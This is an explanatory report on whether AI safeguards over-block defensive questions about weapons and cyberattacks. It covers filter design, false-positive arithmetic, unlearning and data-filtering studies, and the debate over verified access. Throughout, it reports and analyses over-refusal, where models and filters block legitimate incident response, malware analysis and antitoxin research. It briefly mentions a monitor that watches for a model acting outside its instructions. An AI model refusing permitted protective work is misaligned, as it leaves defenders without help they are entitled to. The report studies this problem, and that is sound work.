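# Do AI safeguards over-block defensive questions about weapons and cyberattacks?

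## What protective requests are and how safeguards judge them

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The safeguards focus particularly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People who defend against these threats use the same models, and many of their questions resemble an attacker's. Some security researchers argue that the safeguards now turn away too many of these people. The companies concede that this happens but defend it as a consequence of caution.

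An incident responder, the specialist whom an organisation calls after a break-in to its computers, might find an unfamiliar program on a server and ask an AI model what the program does, what it has altered and whether it will start again after a reboot. The harm has already begun, so the responder needs answers quickly. A researcher trying to develop an antitoxin, a medicine that neutralises a poison made by a living organism, is under less time pressure, because no attack has happened and the work will take months. The researcher asks the model to help design molecules that might bind to the toxin, and will eventually need a supply of the toxin to test them on.

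Both are protective requests: their purpose is to detect, attribute, clean up, treat or defend against an attack.

### The kinds of protective request

Detection comes first in most emergencies. A food laboratory asks which test can tell one toxin from another, or a fire service asks what a radiation meter reading means. Network defenders ask for help searching a system's records for traces of an intruder (log analysis) and writing rules that raise an alarm when such traces appear (detection engineering).

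Attribution means working out the source of an attack or release. A public-health agency might compare the genome of an outbreak strain with those of strains in laboratory collections to judge whether the outbreak was natural. After a cyberattack, part of the evidence comes from malware analysis, in which an analyst takes a hostile program apart to learn how it works and whose earlier programs it resembles.

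Decontamination is the removal of a harmful substance from skin, buildings, soil or water. Its nearest cyber counterpart is incident response, which means getting an intruder out of a network and restoring what the intruder damaged. A routine part of that work is disabling whatever lets the intruder persist in the system, which *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) lists among defenders' tasks.

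A countermeasure prevents or reduces harm from an agent or attack. Vaccines, antitoxins, antidotes and software patches are all countermeasures. So is system hardening, in which defenders close off unneeded access and tighten settings before an attack comes. Checking a patch also counts, and can mean using the defender's own test machine to run the attack that the patch should stop. Campbell points out that a model can rarely distinguish that kind of work from an attack based on a single message, because both sides use the same tools and vocabulary.

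Dual-use knowledge is useful for protection or research but also for causing harm. A boundary request is a legitimate request whose subject lies next to restricted material. Many protective requests are boundary requests, though questions about firewall settings usually are not. Many boundary requests also have no protective purpose, such as a curious student's question about how viruses enter cells. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone who intends harm might want it too. Wybitul places such questions in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who is asking and why, and the wording of the question is not enough to determine either.

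### Where a request can stop

Three safeguards can block a request: the model's training, a filter that the provider runs around the model, and the rules attached to the user's account. Each has access to different information.

Developers train a model on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. A model refusal is one that the model itself writes as a result of this training, and it often comes with a partial substitute. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample responses to a defender who wants a working demonstration of a published software flaw to confirm that a repair holds. In one of them, the model declines to write the demonstration but offers a scanner for affected versions, rules for searching logs, and notes on the fix. The model can judge a request only from the conversation and any attached files. The user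 may describe their employer and purpose there in detail, but Wybitul objects that an adversary can type the same description.

Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, a blunter form of training that aims to remove a body of knowledge from an already trained model. Where these methods succeed, the context of a request no longer matters, because the model lacks the knowledge to help either an antitoxin researcher or a poisoner.

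A provider-side filter is a separate classifier, run by the provider, that can block a request or an answer regardless of whether the model would respond. In OpenAI's sample, this also happens to the same defender, who gets no answer, only a notice beginning "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's filter starts with a fast classifier that checks whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks the response if it falls in a high-risk class. For some uses, further classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes, and can pause delivery of the text until a second check is complete.

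Because the filter also checks the answer, it has more information about the task than the user's message alone provides. It has no more information about the user than the model has, unless the provider adds some from the account. The filter can also be stricter than the model. OpenAI uses it to block dual-use help that training alone would allow, such as help with improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. The filter could therefore block an answer that the model would give to an antitoxin researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates this separation between model and safeguards by describing the two products as one model under two levels of safeguards.

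A blocked request can still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when Claude Fable 5's biology filter flags a request, Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answers it instead. Researchers who count refusals have to decide whether to include these cases.

Account rules use a longer record. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and for patterns that escalate towards harm, and may respond by adding monitoring, restricting some capabilities, or suspending the account. Anthropic also bans accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported bans in 2026 over dual-use biological research that could have aided weapons development. The account record lacks detail about the current task and sometimes does not identify the person. For example, a hospital software company may send thousands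 of clinicians' questions through one account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can penalize one without penalizing all of them. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

At the account level, a provider can also check identity documents, an institutional affiliation or a professional certificate, which are hard to fake and better evidence about a user than anything written in a prompt. Verified access uses this evidence to reduce blocks for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The provider does this through the other two layers, by loosening the filter or the model's limits for that account. It can also tighten them, so the same prompt to the same model can get different results depending on the account. OpenAI, for example, trained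 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

Some interruptions are responses to the model's behaviour rather than to the user's request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions during a long task. The monitor can pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and a defender may well mistake the pause for a judgement on the request.

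### False positives, false negatives and the choice of yardstick

Any system that sorts requests makes two kinds of error.

| | Safeguard allows it | Safeguard blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | Correct: the responder learns what the malware does | False positive: the responder gets no answer |
| Harmful request | False negative: an attacker gets help | Correct: the attacker gets no help |

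A safeguard's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. If it blocks 30 of 1,000 legitimate requests, the rate is 3 percent, no matter how many attackers it also stops.

A provider can block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. Anthropic made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and acknowledges that this causes more false positives. One reason to accept them is that attackers can divide a harmful question into several ordinary-looking ones, each of which would pass a filter with a narrower margin.

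The table doesn't show who decides what belongs in the top row. Anthropic counts a false positive when its filter flags content outside the scope of its own policy, while a defender counts one whenever honest work is blocked. Because these counts can differ, over-refusal here means refusing a request that should be answered under the stated policy or a stated expert standard.

Anthropic's rules treat the responder and the antitoxin researcher differently. The company sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It lists log analysis, incident response, patch management and the reverse engineering of malware as benign, and says that any blocks on them are likely to be false positives. Blocking the responder's question is therefore an over-refusal by the company's own rules. Anthropic also expects this error. In October 2026, it told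 users of its general models on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that the filters might interrupt malware analysis.

As of August 2026, Anthropic's policy was to send requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to the weaker model, even when they came from legitimate researchers. The company acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. Its reason was that medical work sometimes requires dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril began with toxic components of snake venom. Blocking legitimate antitoxin work therefore raises the false-positive rate as defined above but doesn't break Anthropic's rules. It counts as an over-refusal only under another standard, such as the judgment of a panel of biologists that a model should answer.

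This affects the remedy as much as the count. A more accurate filter would help the responder but not the researcher, who needs either a different policy or verified access. Even with verified access, users may still run into model refusals and filter blocks on work their approval covers, according to a later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page.

Some cyber defenders are in the same position as the researcher. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly use techniques for evading security software, but it prohibits help with them because it judges that attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

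### Three claims inside "disproportionate"

People who say that safeguards disproportionately affect defenders may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest claim is that safeguards refuse defensive requests more often than neutral requests on the same subject. Testing it requires matched requests, such as a question about removing a hostile program and an equally technical question about how ordinary programs install themselves. A gap in refusal rates would show that something other than the subject triggers refusals. It would not show that the refusals are mistaken, because protective requests are often closer to restricted material than neutral ones, and a well-designed filter might reasonably refuse more of them. Experts would need to judge which of the refused requests deserved an answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of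 requests from a student cyber-defence competition, makes a related comparison between requests that contain words such as "exploit" or "payload" and requests that do not. Since every request came from a defender, this isolates the effect of wording within defensive work.

A stronger claim is that safeguards refuse defensive requests more often than attack requests, which would make them worse than indiscriminate. Even a high refusal rate for defensive requests can't show this without a comparison to attack requests of similar difficulty on similar subjects. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) makes this comparison, for example by pairing a request to produce a toxin with a request to produce an antitoxin. The results depend on how openly the attack requests state their purpose. If the testers avoid suspicious terms, as a competent attacker would, the safeguards will catch fewer attack requests,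 and defensive requests will look worse treated by comparison. Attack requests that openly state a harmful purpose will make the safeguards look better than they are.

The third claim is that a refusal hurts defenders more than attackers. Campbell and *Defensive Refusal Bias* both argue that attackers can turn to tools without safeguards, while defenders who rely on the protected models lose help when they most need it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, lend this argument some support. But defenders can download them too, unless an employer or a regulator forbids it. The argument is also weaker where the protected model is much better than the alternatives. Anthropic says it has a biology filter because Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. If so, a block would hinder that user considerably.

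Deciding between these positions requires evidence about how long the incident responder waited after a refusal, what the responder used instead, and whether the attacker, refused by the same model, found equivalent help elsewhere. Refusal rates alone are not enough. If both sides were refused equally often, the refusals could still do more damage to a side that had no substitute for the model. A high refusal rate among defenders might do little damage if they could soon get the answer by rephrasing the question or using an approved account.

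## How far defensive and offensive knowledge overlap

If defenders and attackers needed exactly the same knowledge, any safeguard that blocked attackers would also block defenders. Campbell points out that both sides use the same tools and vocabulary, but that doesn't mean they need the same knowledge. A paramedic and a poisoner may both ask about the same nerve agent, but the paramedic needs to know which antidote to give and the poisoner needs to know how to make the agent. The overlap is small for many kinds of protective work but nearly complete for a few.

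### Comparing the kinds of protective work

An attacker using a chemical or biological agent has to obtain or make it, keep it effective and deliver it undetected. An attacker breaking into a computer system has to find a weakness, obtain code that exploits it, and keep control of the machine without alerting its owner. The table roughly compares the knowledge needed for these tasks with the knowledge needed for each kind of protective work.

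| Protective work | Knowledge it shares with attack | Attack knowledge it does not need | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and detection | What distinguishes the agent from others | How to obtain, make or deliver it | Small |
| Protective equipment | How the agent spreads and enters the body | How to obtain, make or deliver it | Small |
| Treatment | What the agent does to the body | How to obtain, make or deliver it | Small |
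| Decontamination | How long the agent lasts and what breaks it down | How to obtain, make or deliver it | Small |
| Log analysis | What traces an intrusion leaves | How to write the intruder's code | Small |
| Incident response and hardening | How intruders get in and stay in | How to build new tools for doing so | Moderate |
| Attribution | How people make or alter agents and hostile programs, in outline | How to carry out the steps | Moderate |
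| Vaccine and antitoxin development | How to handle the agent, and sometimes how to grow or make it | How to make it more harmful or deliver it | Large |
| Malware analysis | How a hostile program works and hides | How to adapt it and use it on new victims | Large |
| Confirming that a flaw is exploitable | How to make the attack work | How to use it undetected on someone else's system | Nearly complete |

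In the first five rows, the defender works mainly from the effects of an agent or an intrusion. A doctor can treat a poisoned patient without knowing how the poison was made, and an analyst can search a log for a known trace without being able to write the program that left it. Refusing these requests therefore denies defenders help while withholding very little from attackers.

Some knowledge treated as hazardous is also useful to defenders. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (WMDP is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its chemistry threat model includes the physical properties of compounds, which also determine what protective equipment a fire crew needs. The chemistry questions also cover methods for analysing a compound, which detection laboratories use, and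 how people are likely to respond to a release, which emergency planners need to know.

The overlap also varies within a row. Running a diagnostic test takes less knowledge of the agent than designing one that will still work if somebody has altered the agent. Similarly, an analyst who applies a detection rule to logs needs to know far less than the person who wrote it. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how several well-known intrusion techniques became widely understood: one person published the technique, another built a tool for it, and a third developed ways to detect it. The third person depended on the work of the first two.

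Malware analysis requires much more offensive detail. Malware writers often scramble their code to hide what it does, and an analyst has to unscramble it, a task called deobfuscation. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* gives this as an example of legitimate work that safeguards can block. To do it well, the analyst has to understand the same methods of concealment as the malware's writer. The program already exists, so its writer learns nothing new from an explanation of how it works. A different attacker could learn from it, particularly if the program were rare. Anthropic classes the reverse engineering of malware as benign, which makes sense if such cases are uncommon.

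### The argument from reproducing a flaw

The case for a nearly complete overlap rests mostly on vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), reports the argument made in July 2026 by Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group. Anley argued that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because the vulnerable code may be unreachable in practice or reachable only in a rare configuration, or the flaw may not let an attacker do what the developers fear.

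The reproduction, a controlled attack on a test system, also helps a company with hundreds of suspected flaws choose which to repair first, because its engineers can see how much damage each one could do. Once the company has a patch, the engineers can run the same attack again. If the attack worked before the patch and fails afterwards, they have good evidence that the patch closes that route. If they never had a working attack, a failure afterwards is very weak evidence, because the attack might have failed anyway.

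Many security professionals therefore count this work as defence. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the US government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The dispute was about AI tools that help people find and fix vulnerabilities.

The argument is convincing for flaws whose effects are uncertain, but not every repair depends on a reproduction. If a supplier has published a patch that is easy to install, a company can install it without first proving that the flaw affects its own systems. A reproduction also requires less than a real attack, because the researcher can stop once the effect appears on the test machine, whereas an attacker usually needs code that works reliably on other people's machines and escapes notice there. Not every vulnerability researcher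 wants a model's help with reproduction, either. Antipov describes some who use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing a supporting tool, and who don't regard the filters as a serious obstacle.

Providers also have a reason to be careful here that the argument does not address. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it as often the hardest part of an attack, which can take a skilled person years for a valuable target. Once somebody has packaged the result, much less skilled people can use it. A model that helps with a reproduction may therefore be providing the part that most attackers lack. Defenders' need for this help doesn't make it safe to offer to everyone.

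### How biology has drawn the line

American biologists faced the same problem two decades earlier, when they had to decide which experiments needed extra scrutiny. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink, proposed reviewing seven classes of experiment with microbes. These were experiments that would:

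- make a vaccine ineffective
- create resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, or make a harmless one harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of hosts it infects
- help it evade diagnosis or detection
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee defined its seven classes of experiment by what the experiment would achieve. Most work on diagnosing or treating a dangerous disease falls outside all seven, even when it involves the same pathogen as a prohibited weapon. But three of the classes cover experiments that would defeat a vaccine, a drug or a diagnostic test. A vaccine developer who wants to know whether a pathogen could escape the vaccine is asking about the first class, and someone developing a robust diagnostic test has a similar reason to ask about the sixth, which covers evading detection.

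Fink's committee expected biodefence research to pose the most severe dual-use dilemmas, and it warned that over-restrictive rules on dangerous pathogens could hold back vaccines, diagnostics, treatments and detection systems. It also opposed a vague new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, because it judged the chilling effect on biodefence research to be a significantly greater risk than the accidental publication of something dangerous. The committee preferred channels of communication between scientists and government to a list of forbidden research areas.

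Work in any of the seven classes would trigger a review rather than a ban. A biosafety committee at the researcher's institution would weigh the benefits and dangers of each project and refer difficult cases to a national body. Those reviewers would have the experimental plan and know who had submitted it. An AI provider's filter usually has only a conversation to assess, so it may have trouble applying a distinction that depends on what the work would achieve.

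The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), by another committee, examined how US policy had developed. By then the government had a formal category, "dual use research of concern", which combined a list of agents and toxins with a list of experiment types. The committee found that the category missed emerging fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing, yet may have constrained some research on listed pathogens more than security required. It also found that open publication can alert people to a danger and give them a basis for developing countermeasures. The committee made no recommendations. It wrote that after decades of effort there was little agreement in the United States or abroad about the right policy, partly because experts held fundamentally different views of the threat.

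AI companies have used both kinds of line. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that block "a narrow class of potentially harmful information", an approach close to that of Fink's committee. A year later, Anthropic was diverting requests across virology, toxicology and molecular design away from Fable 5. A classifier can recognise a subject more easily than it can predict what someone will achieve with an answer, but restricting a whole subject affects far more protective work.

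### Measuring overlap by removing knowledge

Experiments with unlearning and training-data filtering give a rough measure of overlap. If a model can lose the hazardous knowledge but keep its knowledge of neighbouring legitimate subjects, the two are at least partly separable.

The researchers behind *The WMDP Benchmark* tested a form of unlearning called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They first compared a model's internal activity when a prompt described it as an expert in a hazardous topic with its activity when the prompt described it as a novice. They then fed the model hazardous text and adjusted its weights to push its activity towards the novice pattern. To protect everything else, they penalised changes in its activity on ordinary text. The training therefore minimised a sum of two terms,

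total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where a larger α gives more weight to preserving the model's other knowledge.

They applied this to hazardous biology and cybersecurity in two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. They excluded chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning; random guessing would score 25 percent.

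| Test | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 34B model, before | 34B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
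| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Both models lost nearly all of their measurable knowledge of virology, but much less of their knowledge of college biology. The larger model's score on ordinary computer security fell by 38 points, more than twice as much as its score on the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that the researchers wanted to remove. The losses were greatest in the subjects closest to the knowledge targeted for removal, as we would expect if defensive and offensive knowledge overlap.

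Much of this loss may come from the method, however. To protect the model's other knowledge, the researchers used Wikipedia articles on general subjects. They had collected biology and computing texts for this purpose but found that CUT worked better without them, so nothing in the training specifically taught the model to keep introductory virology. In cybersecurity, the topics they trained the model to forget included "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering", so some of the loss in computer security came directly from the choice of topics.

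As a kind of control, the same researchers used CUT to remove economics, law and physics from a model, then tested related subjects that they wanted it to keep. Removing economics damaged the model's knowledge of econometrics, and removing law damaged its knowledge of jurisprudence, but removing physics left mathematics almost intact. These subjects aren't divided into attack and defence, so this kind of damage can occur wherever two subjects are close and the removal method is imprecise. By itself, such damage is therefore weak evidence that defence requires offensive knowledge.

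An overall average can hide this damage. The smaller model lost 29.5 points in virology but only 1.5 points across MMLU as a whole. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a more recent paper, still uses overall MMLU accuracy to measure what a model retains after unlearning WMDP knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

Later researchers removed hazardous text before training to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology keywords, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase. Models trained on the filtered text learned much less of the hazardous biology in WMDP, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

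This looks like a much cleaner separation than CUT achieved, but the researchers did not test the most closely related subject. They used high-school and college biology to represent the harmless knowledge that a model should keep, and excluded virology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. That choice is itself some evidence that harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap, at least in multiple-choice exams. The result therefore gives some reason to think a model could still help a biology student, but it is little evidence either way about a vaccine researcher.

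The filters also removed a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien's team built to recognise hazardous biology caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Any damage from losing the other 56 percent would reflect the classifier's errors, not an overlap between defensive and offensive knowledge.

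Shilov and colleagues, looking for a more precise method, trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology in three ways. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The third method kept all the articles but steered what the model learned from biology into a reserved set of parameters, which the researchers deleted after training. For any given level of performance on neighbouring subjects, the third method removed more biology than either filter. It needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general knowledge. Because the subjects were the same each time, the difference came from the method, so at least part of the damage in the cruder experiments was avoidable.

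Filtering can also harm legitimate work most for reasons unrelated to danger. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed almost exactly as good at predicting others. Most of the loss within the viral group fell on viruses that infect humans but are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the loss among the virus families with enough data to compare. This filter would therefore make the models much less useful to an HIV researcher because the unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses best, not because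 of how useful retroviruses are to an attacker.

The clearest separation so far is between medicine and biology, a harmless stand-in for offensive and defensive knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They filtered the training data in two ways, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the finer filter did less harm to biology. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. With the finer filter, biology declined slightly and more distant subjects did not decline.

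Filtering can therefore separate subjects as close as medicine and biology fairly well. But defenders' and attackers' questions often fall within one subject, where the same experiment had less encouraging results. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell different kinds of text apart. With the filtered models, it could still distinguish medical from non-medical text, but it struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. They concluded that filtering does not allow fine control within a removed field. A model filtered to remove virology would struggle to help a vaccine developer while refusing someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine, because it would lack the knowledge to tell their questions apart.

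However, filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The models did well because they had lost the facts but kept the general ability to read and apply a biology paper, which defenders and attackers both need. A filtered model could therefore still help a vaccine developer who already had the relevant papers, or an attacker who had found them.

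## Why a filter with a low error rate can still block many defenders

A filter will wrongly block some protective requests because defensive and offensive knowledge overlap. Attackers are very rare among a provider's users, so most blocks are mistaken. The provider might still accept thousands of these mistakes because it expects one successful attacker to do far more harm than a refusal does to an honest user.

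### Most blocks fall on legitimate users

In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 527 blocked requests is harmful.

Both error rates sound low, but legitimate requests are so common that even a small share of them far outnumbers the attacks. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson studied the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance.

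In the example, catching more attackers would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 10, only about one block in 501 would be correct. Cutting wrongful blocks to 0.05 percent of legitimate requests would help much more, raising the share to one in 54. For half of all blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 105,000.

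A provider can also apply the filter to less traffic. For example, OpenAI's system closely examines only conversations that touch on a sensitive subject. Suppose that all 10 harmful requests are among 10,000 on sensitive subjects. If the filter still wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of the legitimate requests, it would block only about 50 of them, and about one in six blocked requests would be harmful. But the error rate would probably rise, because the legitimate requests in this group are the ones that most resemble attacks.

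### An average can hide the defenders

In a second invented example, 1 percent of requests are protective. The filter blocks 20 percent of these and 0.1 percent of all other requests. Out of 1,000,000 requests, it blocks 2,000 of the 10,000 protective ones and 990 of the other 990,000. The overall block rate is about 0.3 percent, but about two thirds of the blocked requests are protective.

Most users of this system would never notice the filter, and the provider could truthfully report that it affects very few requests. But the overall rate is weak evidence about defenders, because at 0.3 percent the filter might be blocking no protective requests or as many as 30 percent of them. If the rate for defenders doubled to 40 percent, the overall rate would rise only to 0.5 percent. To learn how often the filter blocks defenders, the provider would have to sort a sample of requests by purpose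 and calculate a separate rate for the protective ones.

A rate per request also understates the disruption, because an investigation usually takes many requests. If each request had an independent 20 percent chance of being blocked, a responder would get through ten without a block only about 11 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance per request, that would rise to about 99 percent. In practice, blocks probably cluster, since a conversation that sets off the filter once is likely to do so again. Some responders would then be blocked repeatedly and others not at all.

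### When it is rational to block an honest user

A provider that understands all this may still be right to block. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the provider knows, that a request has harmful intent. Let *B* be the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate user, and *H* the added harm of helping an attacker. If the provider answers, the expected value is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

A block produces neither the benefit nor the harm, so its value is zero. The provider should therefore block when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to

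*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows.

| *H* compared with *B* | Block if *p* is above | Answer only if the request is at least this likely to be legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Suppose that *H* is 10,000 times *B* and a request is 99.98 percent likely to be legitimate. The 0.02 percent chance that it is not legitimate is twice the threshold. Answering would bring an expected benefit of about *B* and an expected harm of 2*B*, so blocking the request is rational even though the user is almost certainly honest.

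In the first example, a blocked request had a 1-in-527 chance of being harmful, so by the same reasoning those blocks are worthwhile if *H* is more than about 526 times *B*. Even if 99.8 percent of the requests a filter blocks are legitimate, that alone doesn't show that the filter is too strict.

Nobody can look up *B* and *H*, however. *BioSecBench-Refusal* describes the acceptable level of dual-use risk as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms". *B* also differs greatly between users. An incident responder in the middle of an attack loses far more from a refusal than a curious student. If the responder's *B* were 50 times the usual value, the threshold in the last row of the table would rise from 0.01 to about 0.5 percent, and a request with a 1-in-527 chance of being harmful would be worth answering. A filter that applies one threshold to a whole subject doesn't account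 for this difference.

A company may also weigh the benefits of helping defenders and the risks of helping attackers differently than the public would. Much of the benefit of defensive work goes to people who aren't the company's customers, such as the patients of a hospital that recovers from an attack. But if the model helps an attacker, the company will get much of the blame.

### What would change the decision

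Verification lowers *p*. Suppose that 90 percent of legitimate users would pass a provider's check of identity and purpose, but only 5 percent of attackers would. Passing then cuts the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 18. The chance that the request is harmful falls from 0.02 percent to about 0.001 percent, well below the 0.01 percent threshold, so the provider should answer it. Verification doesn't make the information less dangerous, so if *H* were more than about 90,000 times *B*, the provider should refuse even this verified user.

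Freely available substitutes lower *H*, because *H* counts only the harm that the provider's help adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea, called marginal risk, to decisions about releasing open-weight models: a model that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds very little risk. If a substitute cut *H* from 10,000 to 1,000 times *B*, the threshold would rise to 0.1 percent, and the provider should answer the same request without verification.

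But defenders can use substitutes too, which lowers *B*. If a substitute reduces *B* and *H* by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. The case for a looser filter therefore holds only if substitutes are more useful to attackers than to defenders. That might be true if, for example, employers forbid their security staff to use foreign open-weight models.

A block also prevents less harm if attackers can get past it. If it stops only one attacker in ten, the provider should count only a tenth of *H*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that 89.6 percent of the novices who used AI models from 2025 gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues took this as a reason for stronger safeguards, but it is equally a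 reason to doubt that those safeguards prevented enough harm to justify many wrongful refusals.

### Whether attackers can simply go elsewhere

The dispute over access for cyber defenders is largely about the size of *H*. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that *H* is small because attackers already have powerful open-weight models. These are only a few months behind closed models, and attackers can remove their safety training and tune them for attacks. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them.

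Saxe also expects defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software for flaws before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers gain less because they could already break into almost any organisation without AI. Saxe therefore wants companies to make advanced cyber capabilities widely available, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse.

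Many security professionals share at least part of this view. Axios reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June 2026 urging the US government to reverse its restrictions on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage.

Some attackers have moved away from closed models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop malware. Other attackers have kept using closed models despite the monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude. Anthropic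 also examined 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

These attackers seem to have used Anthropic's less capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the company found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, which was distillation (training another model on their answers). The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away. But the models were available for only part of that period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

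#### How far behind the open models are

In general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

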